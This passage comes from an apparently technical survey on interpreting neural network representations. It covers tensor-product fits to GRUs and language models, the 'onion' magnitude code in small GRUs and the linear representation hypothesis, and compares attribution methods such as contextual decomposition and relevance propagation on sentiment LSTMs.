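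The survey itself describes such a solution. Zanzotto and Lorenzo Dell'Arciprete's distributed trees (2012) use a shuffled circular convolution to encode a whole tree, and every smaller structure inside it, in a short vector. The objection therefore applies to plain convolution, not to holographic vectors in general.

### The convolution conjecture

In 2015 Zanzotto, Ferrone and Marco Baroni proposed that much the same happens in models not designed for decoding. Their convolution conjecture, as Ferrone and Zanzotto summarise it, is that any model that composes vectors preserves structural information, which reappears in the dot product of two composed vectors.

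Tensor products show what this means. The dot product of two of them splits into comparisons between their parts:

$$\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j g_j \otimes s_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (f_i \cdot g_j)(r_i \cdot s_j)$$

With perpendicular roles, only fillers in the same role contribute to the similarity of two structures. In Lewis's example, "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.5. If "fluffy" fills an adjective role and the animal fills a noun role, the similarity of "fluffy cat" and "fluffy dog" is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If "fluffy" is instead the role that the animal fills, the similarity is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as without the adjective. One can also test for a single part, such as $\mathbf{cat} \otimes \mathbf{noun}$, by taking its dot product with the whole.

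The conjecture is too strong as a claim about every model that composes. The parity network from the previous section combines its inputs by applying one function repeatedly, yet keeps only one bit. The survey also applies the conjecture inconsistently. It classes recurrent and recursive networks as models that compose, which by the conjecture should make them interpretable, but then says they are not interpretable. One has to test whether a given trained network composes its inputs like a tensor product.

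### Replacing a trained encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, developed such a test. They trained GRUs to encode a sequence of up to six digits as a vector of 60 numbers and then reproduce it. Next, they fitted a tensor product decomposition network to the encoder's vectors. This network takes the digits and a proposed set of roles, and computes

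$$\hat{E} = M\, \text{vec}\Big(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Big)$$

where vec lays the matrix out as a vector. Training adjusts the role vectors, the filler vectors and the matrix $M$ to bring $\hat{E}$ as close as possible to the real encoding. There is no recurrence, and no tanh.

They then removed the GRU encoder, gave $\hat{E}$ to the original decoder without retraining it, and counted how often the decoder still produced the whole sequence correctly, which they call the substitution accuracy. It was over 99% with roles that give each digit's distance from both ends of the sequence, 87% with positions counted only from the left, and 11% with positions counted only from the right.

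The roles changed with the task. The table gives the substitution accuracy for GRUs trained on four tasks. "Interleave" means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | No positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
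| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The first three rows are evidence against Ferrone and Zanzotto's argument from non-linearity. A GRU applies sigmoids and tanhs at every step, yet a sum of products can replace its final vector with almost no loss. The last row supports their argument from training. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a formula that ignores that order did almost as well as the best one, which suggests that the network had discarded most of the information about it.

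Architecture mattered too, the decoder more than the encoder. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, networks with a tree-shaped decoder fitted best with tree positions as roles, whatever the encoder. Networks with a bidirectional decoder, which works from both ends at once, did not fit any of the proposed roles. When the encoder was also bidirectional, the network reproduced only 83% of sequences, so it may not have learned a reliable code.

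### Little structure in sentence encoders

The results were different for encoders of real sentences. McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to four of them: the Stanford tensor network, which Socher and colleagues had trained only on sentiment labels; InferSent and SPINN, which had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another; and Skip-thought, which had learned to predict neighbouring sentences. They had no decoder to test the fitted vectors on, so they trained classifiers on the real vectors and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted ones.

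On three of the four tasks, including word order in the formula made little difference. For the sentiment network, average agreement was 81% without positions and 82–83% with them. The fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, is more sensitive to structure. There, tree positions raised agreement from 49% to 67% for the sentiment network and from 58% to 76% for SPINN. Skip-thought stayed at 36–37% with every set of roles.

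McCoy and colleagues suggest that these vectors mostly record which words occur, plus some incomplete information about structure. They checked this with analogies such as "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know", which holds if positions are counted from the left but not if they are counted from the right. Analogies that hold only if word order is ignored fitted worst for all four encoders, so the vectors did encode some structure. The encoders might also use roles that nobody had proposed.

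The fitting error with tree positions was about a third lower than with no positions. This is some evidence that the sentiment network's vectors kept part of the tree's structure, even though it was trained only to predict sentiment labels. But agreement between two classifiers' answers is a much weaker result than recovering the words.

### Letting a network find the roles

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, removed the need to guess the roles. Their network, ROLE, has a dictionary of 50 role vectors and an LSTM that reads the input and assigns each word a mixture of roles. A penalty during training pushes each mixture towards a single role. ROLE learns the roles, the filler vectors and the final matrix together by fitting the vectors of an already trained network.

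They applied it to SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". A GRU with 100 units translated 98.5% of the test commands correctly. The table shows how often its decoder still gave the right actions when it received a fitted vector.

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Learned, mixtures allowed | 94.8% |
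| Learned, one role per word, formula refitted | 92.4% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| Both positions | 10.7% |
| Position from left | 6.7% |
| No positions | 4.5% |
| Tree position | 4.3% |

The result is an explicit equation for the encoding of any command $s_1 \dots s_T$:

$$e = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t) \otimes r(s_t) + b$$

This equation is linear once the roles are given, but a word's role depends on the rest of the command. An LSTM assigns the roles, so the context dependence that a squashing function makes possible now comes from that assignment.

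Soulos and colleagues therefore also wrote rules by hand to describe how ROLE assigns roles. ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and 47 rules correctly predicted every role in 98.7% of the 20,910 commands. Some of the rules are easy to understand. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and", so the decoder could use it to detect two commands in sequence. Role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", which reverse the order of the actions. Other rules are much more arbitrary. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the rules may explain why such networks fail on SCAN commands that differ systematically from their training data.

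To test whether the parts matter individually, Soulos and colleagues edited the GRU's own vectors. For example, they subtracted the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role and added the one for "around". Five such edits in a row turned "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" into "look right thrice after walk around right thrice", and the decoder produced the correct actions after each edit. They report high accuracy across many such sequences of edits.

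Fodor and McLaughlin had argued against Smolensky's tensor products that a part which is not literally present in a vector cannot cause anything. These edits are hard to reconcile with that claim, because the vector for a bound word is spread over all 100 entries, yet replacing it with another word's vector changes the output as replacing the word itself would. Chalmers's experiment with active and passive sentences lacked this kind of intervention.

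ROLE usually fitted the four sentence encoders better than the hand-made roles did, but the results still showed little sign of structure. For InferSent, ROLE's error was only 7% below that of a formula without positions. The sentiment network was again the clearest exception, with an error 41% below that of the formula.

### What a good fit proves

A fitted tensor product builds a vector from known words, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that the words can be recovered from the vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained to copy or reverse six tokens. The average substitution accuracy was 99.97%. They then derived linear probes from the fitted matrices by approximately inverting $W$ and unbinding one position at a time. These probes worked about as well as probes trained in the usual way, but for the GRUs and LSTMs both kinds did badly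 at some positions.

The one-unit network without tanh, from the first section, is an example of this. After three bits its state is $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$, a perfect tensor product whose roles are the numbers 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Unbinding fails because the three roles share one dimension, but the bits are still recoverable. GRUs can similarly store sequences by magnitude.

A fit can also use more information than the network does. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that if a network records only positions from the left, roles that include positions from both the left and the right will still fit it perfectly, because the formula does not have to use the extra detail. A good fit therefore shows that the formula contains what the decoder needs. Finding out which roles the network uses would require removing parts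 of the formula until it stops working.

But flexibility alone does not explain the good fits. On sequences of letters, the 21 roles that combine both positions fitted better than the 729 roles defined by a letter's two neighbours.

The network might instead have no separate fillers and roles, only an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "C in third place". A tensor product with enough dimensions can imitate this. To rule it out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs when fitting the formula, then tested it on sequences that contained them. If pairs were unrelated, the formula could at best place the letters from familiar pairs and arrange the rest at random, so with three withheld pairs it would be right one time in six. It did much better than that for all the networks except a transformer trained to interleave letters and the language model GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

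Even then, the fit cannot distinguish Smolensky's scheme from Plate's. Plate's circular convolution sums entries of the tensor product, so the final matrix $W$ can perform it. McCoy and colleagues note that the same is true of all the major schemes for binding vectors. The fit also describes only the finished vector, not how the network computes it or how the decoder uses it.

### Bindings in language models

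Language models make the search harder because they keep a separate vector for every token. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop at the end of a sentence, the first position where a model has processed the whole sentence. They took its vector from several layers in each of seven models and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from it. The decoder always correctly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". When the sentences were longer and had varied grammar, it usually reproduced more than half of the sentences word for word.

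A tensor product with both positions as roles could also replace these vectors, and it improved on them for the longer sentences. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decoder got 71% of sentences right from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors are noisy versions of a symbolic structure. They may be right, but the fitted vectors had an advantage because the formula built them from the correct words, so only the 71% measures how much the decoder recovered from the model.

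This experiment could not show that the models use the structure, because the decoder was a new network. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors, at every layer and for every token that varied between inputs, and let the model continue. They did this for arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of grammatical transformation. The best roles described how each earlier token related to the current one within the task, for instance that the earlier token was the subject noun and the current one was the object's adjective. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's original accuracy on all six tasks.

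They also edited parts of the vectors in 31 ways, and the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked in 98% of cases, as did moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace that word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of other tokens, so the model seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about words.

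Success in such edits doesn't always favour tensor products over simpler descriptions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that 192 separate linear directions, one for each of three states of each of the 64 squares, reveal the whole board. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a map from the hidden state to a matrix $B$, and scored each combination by

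$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^T B f_c$$

The tensor product reached the same accuracy as the separate directions, 99%, with 58% of the parameters. The square vectors also formed a pattern that reflected the rows and columns of the board. But when Lee and colleagues changed the state of a square inside the model, edits based on either description brought the errors in the predicted moves close to zero, so the edits alone are no reason to prefer the tensor product.

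McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often struggle with a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, which is puzzling if they bind words to roles systematically. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject, for example, made many mistakes when it was the object. One explanation they offer is that training may give vectors a systematic structure only for the combinations it includes. Their results on withheld pairs do not contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs only from the formula, and the networks had already learned them.

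## A recurrent network that stores a sequence by magnitude

Tensor products can imitate the states of small GRUs almost perfectly, yet Zhang and McCoy found that linear probes built from them did badly at some positions. Csordás and colleagues had already found a likely reason in 2024. Their smallest GRUs stored every token of a sequence in the same directions of the hidden state and encoded its position only by magnitude. They reached this conclusion after two simpler hypotheses failed.

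The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units and learned to repeat random sequences of one to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After reading a sequence and a start marker, a network had to produce the tokens in order, using each output as its next input. Only the final hidden state carried over from reading to output, so it had to store the whole sequence. The networks repeated 95% to 100% of new sequences without a mistake.

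### The linear representation hypothesis

Csordás and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis, a common assumption in interpretability research that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. A feature here is any property a researcher wants to detect or change, such as positive sentiment or "the third token is C". If a feature has its own direction, a weighted sum can detect it, and adding a vector can change it.

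Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some or many features work this way, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak form well and called the strong form much more speculative.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

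### Swapping parts of the state between two inputs

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the token in that position. Csordás and colleagues tested it by swapping subspaces between inputs. Suppose one input is Q A M S and another is C X T Z. If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying those two subspaces from the second input's final state into the first's should make the network output C A T S.

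Nobody knows in advance which directions belong to which position. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained a rotation matrix $R$, which gives the state new coordinates, and an assignment of each coordinate to at most one position. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two final states, and let $m$ be 1 for the coordinates of the chosen positions and 0 for the rest. The edited state is

$$h' = R^T\big(m \odot R h_2 + (1-m) \odot R h_1\big)$$

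With the GRU's weights fixed, training adjusted only $R$ and the assignment so that the GRU would output the expected mixture. The method comes from causal abstraction, a formal theory of testing explanations by intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed the theory in *Causal Abstraction* to keep interpretability researchers from telling "just-so" stories.

| | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
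| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences repeated exactly | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swapping one subspace per token pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a token at its position's scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe reads the whole sequence | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

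The largest networks did keep a subspace for each position. The smallest did the task almost as well, but the swaps never worked on them.

The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could use these pairs to produce the sequence. After producing A, it could retrieve the stored pair that begins with A and output the other token. Pairs alone would not be enough for sequences in which a token occurs twice, but these networks handled those too. Swapping pairs worked at 256 units and about half the time at 128, but still failed at 64 and below.

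At 256 units, a linear probe decoded 89% of the sequences, but swaps of single positions worked only 18% of the time. The network did not store the tokens in separate parts of its state that could be exchanged one by one.

The method itself could have caused the failures at 64 units. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs. Swapping pairs worked on 95% of inputs in these networks, so the method can find subspaces in a state of that size. The 48-unit network did not learn this version of the task well, so there is no equally good check for it.

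### How closing gates turn order into size

The behavior of the gates suggested a third hypothesis. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply and at different times, so each unit kept the value it held when its gate closed. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed slowly and together.

In the notation used for GRUs above, let $z_t = 1 - u_t$ be the share of the new candidate that a gate lets in. If we simplify by treating the candidate as a fixed vector for each token, the token at position $j$ ends up in the final state with the weight

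$$z_j \,(1 - z_{j+1})(1 - z_{j+2}) \cdots (1 - z_L)$$

where $L$ is the length of the sequence. With a constant gate of 0.5, three tokens get weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the latest is the largest. A gate that closes from 1 to 0.29 to 0.10 gives 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10 instead. Now the first token is the largest, and each later one is 0.4 times the one before. This is the order in which the network has to output them.

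A single number is enough to show how the network can get them back. Let A be 1 and B be −1, and write the first token at full size and the second at 0.4:

| Sequence | B B | B A | A B | A A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The sign of the state gives the first token, because the second is too small to change it. For 0.6, the first token is A. The network outputs A, receives it as its next input and subtracts it at full size, which leaves −0.4. The sign is now negative, so the second token is B. Longer sequences work the same way for any factor below 0.5, because the later tokens then add up to less than the one being read. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next one.

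A toy network stores a sequence this way with a factor of 0.4, learning only the token vectors and the output weights. All five trained copies repeated every test sequence. The network writes to its state by addition, with no squashing function, but reading from the state is non-linear because the network has to identify the token with the largest magnitude before it can find the next.

### Editing one layer of the onion

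To test the hypothesis on real GRUs, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token in the final state by adding

$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

Each token has one learned vector $e$ for all positions. The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position $j$, and each unit has its own $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The decoder then produced the sequence with the new token in place 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. With both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy was 21%.

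The edit also worked on the big networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that those networks also close their gates in sequence, and that different decay rates in different units can imitate this closely enough. A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that a network uses magnitude, and the case that the small networks do so also depends on the subspace swaps failing and the gates closing together. The edit is not flexible enough to fit every network, though. It worked only 41% of the time on the 64-unit networks that did not see their own outputs.

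### Why no direction isolates the second token

In the one-number example, the states in increasing order have B, A, B, A as their second token, so no threshold can separate the two cases. More units don't help if they all use the same scales. Take any direction, and let $f(a)$ be the weighted sum it gives for the vector of token $a$. The whole state then gives $f(\text{first}) + 0.4 f(\text{second})$. For this score to tell A from B in second place whatever the first token is, the lowest score with A second must be above the highest score with B second:

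$$f_{\min} + 0.4 f(A) > f_{\max} + 0.4 f(B)$$

This requires $0.4\,(f(A) - f(B))$ to be greater than $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$. But A and B are tokens, so $f(A) - f(B)$ is at most $f_{\max} - f_{\min}$, and multiplying it by 0.4 cannot make it greater. Any direction that responds to A in the second position responds more strongly to A in the first.

The argument fails when units use different scales. If one unit holds $x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and another holds $x_1 + 0.8x_2$, their difference is $0.4x_2$, so a linear reader can recover the second token. This is roughly what happens in the large GRUs, whose gates close at different times.

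Real networks are messier than this idealised code, but the code accounts for the probe results on the 64-unit GRU from the first section. The linear probe got 1% of sequences right and the small feed-forward network 4%. A new GRU trained to decode the state without seeing its own outputs got 25%. A probe that peeled off one token at a time, using the same kind of scales as the edit, got 97%. A large enough feed-forward network could in principle peel off the tokens in its layers, so Csordás and colleagues go too far in concluding that decoding is "impossible" without feeding the outputs back.

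### The same GRU with a readable state

The networks trained without their own outputs are also the best evidence on Ferrone and Zanzotto's argument. At 64 units they repeated the test sequences almost perfectly, and a linear probe read 89% of the sequences from their final states, compared with 1% for the ordinary networks. Both kinds of network have the same form of update, the same non-linear functions and the same task, and differ only in whether the decoder receives its previous output. A network that cannot peel has to store its tokens in a form that can be read without peeling, which lets a linear probe read them too.

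The magnitude code seems to be a way to save space. It needs only 30 directions, while giving every token a separate direction in every position takes 30 × 9 = 270, which is a lot to fit into 64 dimensions. General results also suggest that non-linear reading saves space. A classical result in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, is that if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are present at once, a state needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions when the reader can be non-linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that with a linear reader, the number grows roughly with the square of $k$. These results leave the constants open, so they don't settle whether 64 units are enough for a non-linear reader but too few for a linear one.

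Storing a sequence this way requires high numerical precision. At a factor of 0.4, the ninth token would enter at a magnitude of about 0.0007, while the 16-bit numbers that Csordás and colleagues tried are at least 0.004 apart just below 1. The networks still worked, perhaps because many units hold copies of the same information and their rounding errors average out. Nobody has measured how much information such a code can hold.

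### What linear tools would have concluded

The 64-unit network repeats the sequence, so it must have stored it, even though the probes and subspace swaps failed. If the network had output only a label, its output would not have shown this, and a researcher would naturally have concluded from the failed tests that the sequence was lost.

Linear probes can also fail because they look for the wrong feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Csordás and colleagues tried two sets of features, single tokens and pairs, and a third set might have been linear. Their positive evidence for magnitude makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

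Whether the onion refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the state is a sum of one vector per feature, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each feature. If "A in second place" counts as a feature whose vector is 0.4 times that of "A in first place", the onion has linear representation but not linear accessibility.

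In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defines a linear representation as one in which features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes only its intensity. The onion meets the first condition but not the second, because increasing a token's magnitude changes its position in the sequence. Olah thought that if linearity in this sense failed, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" on many questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

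The result is a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the vast majority are, which Smith's strong form also allows. The code appeared only in networks of 64 units or fewer, on a task that required only memorisation. Csordás and colleagues concede that it suits only tasks that read a sequence out in order or in reverse, because reaching the fifth token means first removing four others. They argue that large language models could still need something similar, since they have to fit very many features into comparatively small states.

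### The danger of allowing any map

The most serious objection to giving up linear tools is that non-linear ones may match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied subspace swaps in which an arbitrary invertible function replaces the rotation $R$. It proved that such a function can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions that include injective hidden states.

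They also trained such functions on language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The swaps succeeded 100% of the time even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. So a perfect score can come entirely from the trained function. The swaps mostly failed when the test sentences used names not in the training sentences.

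This objection applies much less to the onion edit than to a general non-linear map. The edit's form was fixed before training, and for a 64-unit network it has about 2,200 adjustable numbers, roughly as many as a rotation in 64 dimensions. It worked on new sequences and did badly on small networks that store tokens differently. Researchers still have no general rule for how complicated a map may be. Csordás and colleagues found the right form by looking at the gates, but a large model may contain no such obvious clue.

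### Looking for similar codes in larger models

Lee, Canby and colleagues (September 2026) list the onion code only for GRUs, and the non-linear codes they list for language models are mostly circles and spirals. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to do calendar arithmetic. Circles are closer to ordinary linear features than onions are. A circle needs two dimensions instead of one, but a linear reader can still pick out its plane, and Olah expected most methods to adapt to such features with little change.

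Onions may be less common in transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a standard size, which may push them to encode information in directions, since rescaling doesn't affect those. But rescaling a whole state also preserves the relative magnitudes of the onion's layers. The classifier inside Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe rescales its input this way and still finds the token stored at the largest magnitude. The steering paper still considers the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, though it finds linear directions a good approximation for some features.

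Small recurrent networks can also record order by direction, because each step of a linear recurrence can turn an old input to a new direction that marks its age. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that had to output the input from a fixed number of steps earlier. When there were too many features for two units, the networks tended to keep some features at every age the task required and drop the others entirely.

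The closest follow-up in larger models is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a tool many researchers use to find features. Sparse autoencoders describe a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The standard kind chooses all the directions at once, from a single set of weighted sums. The variant chooses them one at a time. It finds the direction that best matches the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the variant, cites the onion result as one of its reasons for this approach.

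On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, this version reconstructed the states more accurately than standard versions with the same number of active features. It also found more features that respond to both pictures and captions. These results show that peeling finds structure that a single linear step misses. They don't show that the models use peeling, because Costa and colleagues measured reconstruction and not the effect on the models' outputs. Their tool also couldn't decode an onion representation by itself. Given the state for A A, it would remove 1.4 copies of A in one step, and the researcher would have to know the scales to see that A had occurred twice.

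## Sentiment classifiers: explaining an output without recovering the input

A sentiment classifier only labels a review positive or negative, so it could discard nearly every word of the review and still be right. Even so, people have explained the outputs of such classifiers in some detail.

Ferrone and Zanzotto called networks for language "a deep mystery", unlike networks for images, which they thought people could examine and understand. The names of an LSTM's gates explain little about how it works. The term "forget gate" accurately describes a number that shrinks a stored value, but not which values the network stores or how they affect the output. Looking at individual units helps only a little. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports that Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found a few entries of the cell state with a recognisable meaning, such as whether the text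 is inside quotation marks, but could not interpret most of the others.

### Dividing a tanh between two inputs

Attribution divides the output among the words, giving each word a number instead of offering a narrative explanation. The division can be exact in networks with linear state updates, but it depends on where the state's zero point lies, and a tanh adds another ambiguity.

When a = b = 1, tanh(a + b) is 0.96. Adding a first raises the value from 0 to 0.76, and adding b then raises it by only 0.20. Adding b first reverses these contributions. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.48. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players.

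Averaging looks like the obvious answer here because the inputs are equal. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, the output is 0.462, and there are several reasonable ways to divide it:

| Method | Share of a | Share of b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a first | 0.905 | −0.443 | 0.462 |
| b first | 1.224 | −0.762 | 0.462 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.064 | −0.602 | 0.462 |
| In proportion to a and b | 1.386 | −0.924 | 0.462 |
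| Effect of removing each input | 1.224 | −0.443 | 0.781 |

The shares assigned by each of the first four methods add up to the output, but b's share more than doubles between the first method and the fourth. The network computes only the tanh of the sum, so its computation gives no reason to prefer one division over another.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and his co-authors built a method for LSTMs on the average of the orders. One chooses a phrase and splits the hidden state at every step into two parts,

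$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything that involves other words. The cell state splits in the same way.

Inside each gate, a squashing function acts on a sum of up to four terms: the current word, the two parts of the old state, and the bias. Averaging over the orders in which one could add these terms turns the result into a sum of separate contributions. For two terms, the contribution of the first is

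$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The LSTM then multiplies gates by other values, and the method expands each product into separate terms. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.3 to a gate and 0.5 to the candidate, while other words contribute 0.4 and −0.2. The gate times the candidate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The method assigns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the phrase and the other three terms, which add up to 0.06, to $\gamma$. At the end, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the output weights gives the phrase's score.

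The two parts always add up to the real state, but the method's designers chose to send every mixed product to $\gamma$ and to average the orders. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore calls the decomposition an approximation that cannot give a word's exact impact on the predicted label.

Keeping the mixed products out of $\beta$ makes it possible to measure negation. Murdoch and colleagues took the score of a whole phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the phrase it negates. The remainder measures the effect of combining them. In an LSTM trained on the Stanford group's movie reviews, these remainders clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive from those that make it negative. Removing words and measuring the change in the output separated them less well, with many remainders of both types near zero.

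In "used to be my favorite", the method also scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues counted this against the earlier methods, but those methods may be measuring something different. "Favorite" here refers to something the reviewer no longer likes, so a method that measures the word's effect in context could reasonably score it as negative.

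Their quantitative tests have the same weakness. They compared word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a classifier that gives every word a fixed weight. The correlation was 0.76 on the movie reviews, against 0.72 for the best earlier method, and 0.52 on Yelp reviews, where one earlier method reached 0.56. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) objected that logistic regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the movie reviews correctly and the logistic regression 83.2%, so the two can't work in quite the same way. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the scores are sensible, not that they describe the LSTM.

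### Passing relevance backwards through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. The score for the chosen class is the total relevance, and each layer passes its relevance to the layer below. For a unit that adds up weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A squashing function passes its relevance on unchanged. For a single tanh, this is the proportional division in the table above.

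Products need their own rule. For a gate multiplied by a value, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance to the value and none to the gate. They argued that this already includes the gate's effect, because a value that the gate has shrunk contributes less to the layer above and so receives less relevance from it. This is true of the value, but the rule, like the exact split for Mamba, gives a word no relevance for erasing what came before, as "but" might.

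The method gives plausible results on short phrases. Across 213 phrases such as "not good" that an LSTM had labelled negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for that label, and the positive word had −1.4. In "very good", both words supported the positive label, with 1.1 for "very" and 4.5 for "good". Unlike contextual decomposition, the method does not score the combination separately, so the scores of the two words have to include the effect of negating "good".

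### Checking attributions against a known answer

Nobody knows the correct relevance of a word in a film review, so Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit on arithmetic. Each sequence contained two marked numbers, and the network had to ignore the others and output either the sum of the marked numbers or the first minus the second. A good explanation should assign all the relevance to those two numbers. For subtraction, the first number's relevance should rise as that number increases, and the second number's relevance should fall as that number increases.

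Contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and removal of inputs were all nearly perfect on addition. The table gives the averages for subtraction over 50 trained networks.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to gates | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
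| Relevance propagation, shared with gates in proportion | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Removing inputs | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

Addition doesn't depend on order, but subtraction does, so the network has to use its gates to distinguish the first number from the second. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate, which makes the averages in contextual decomposition inaccurate. Removing a number may fail because the network was never trained on a sequence with only one. The good result for the rule that ignores gates partly supports it, although the task contains nothing like "but", which would change how the network treats other inputs.

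Arras and colleagues also deleted up to three words from real sentences, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct label scores 100. Relevance propagation scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition can therefore find the words that matter for sentiment even though it fails at subtraction. Finding important words is easier than dividing credit correctly among the inputs, and neither shows how the network arrives at its answer.

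### A line that stores a running total

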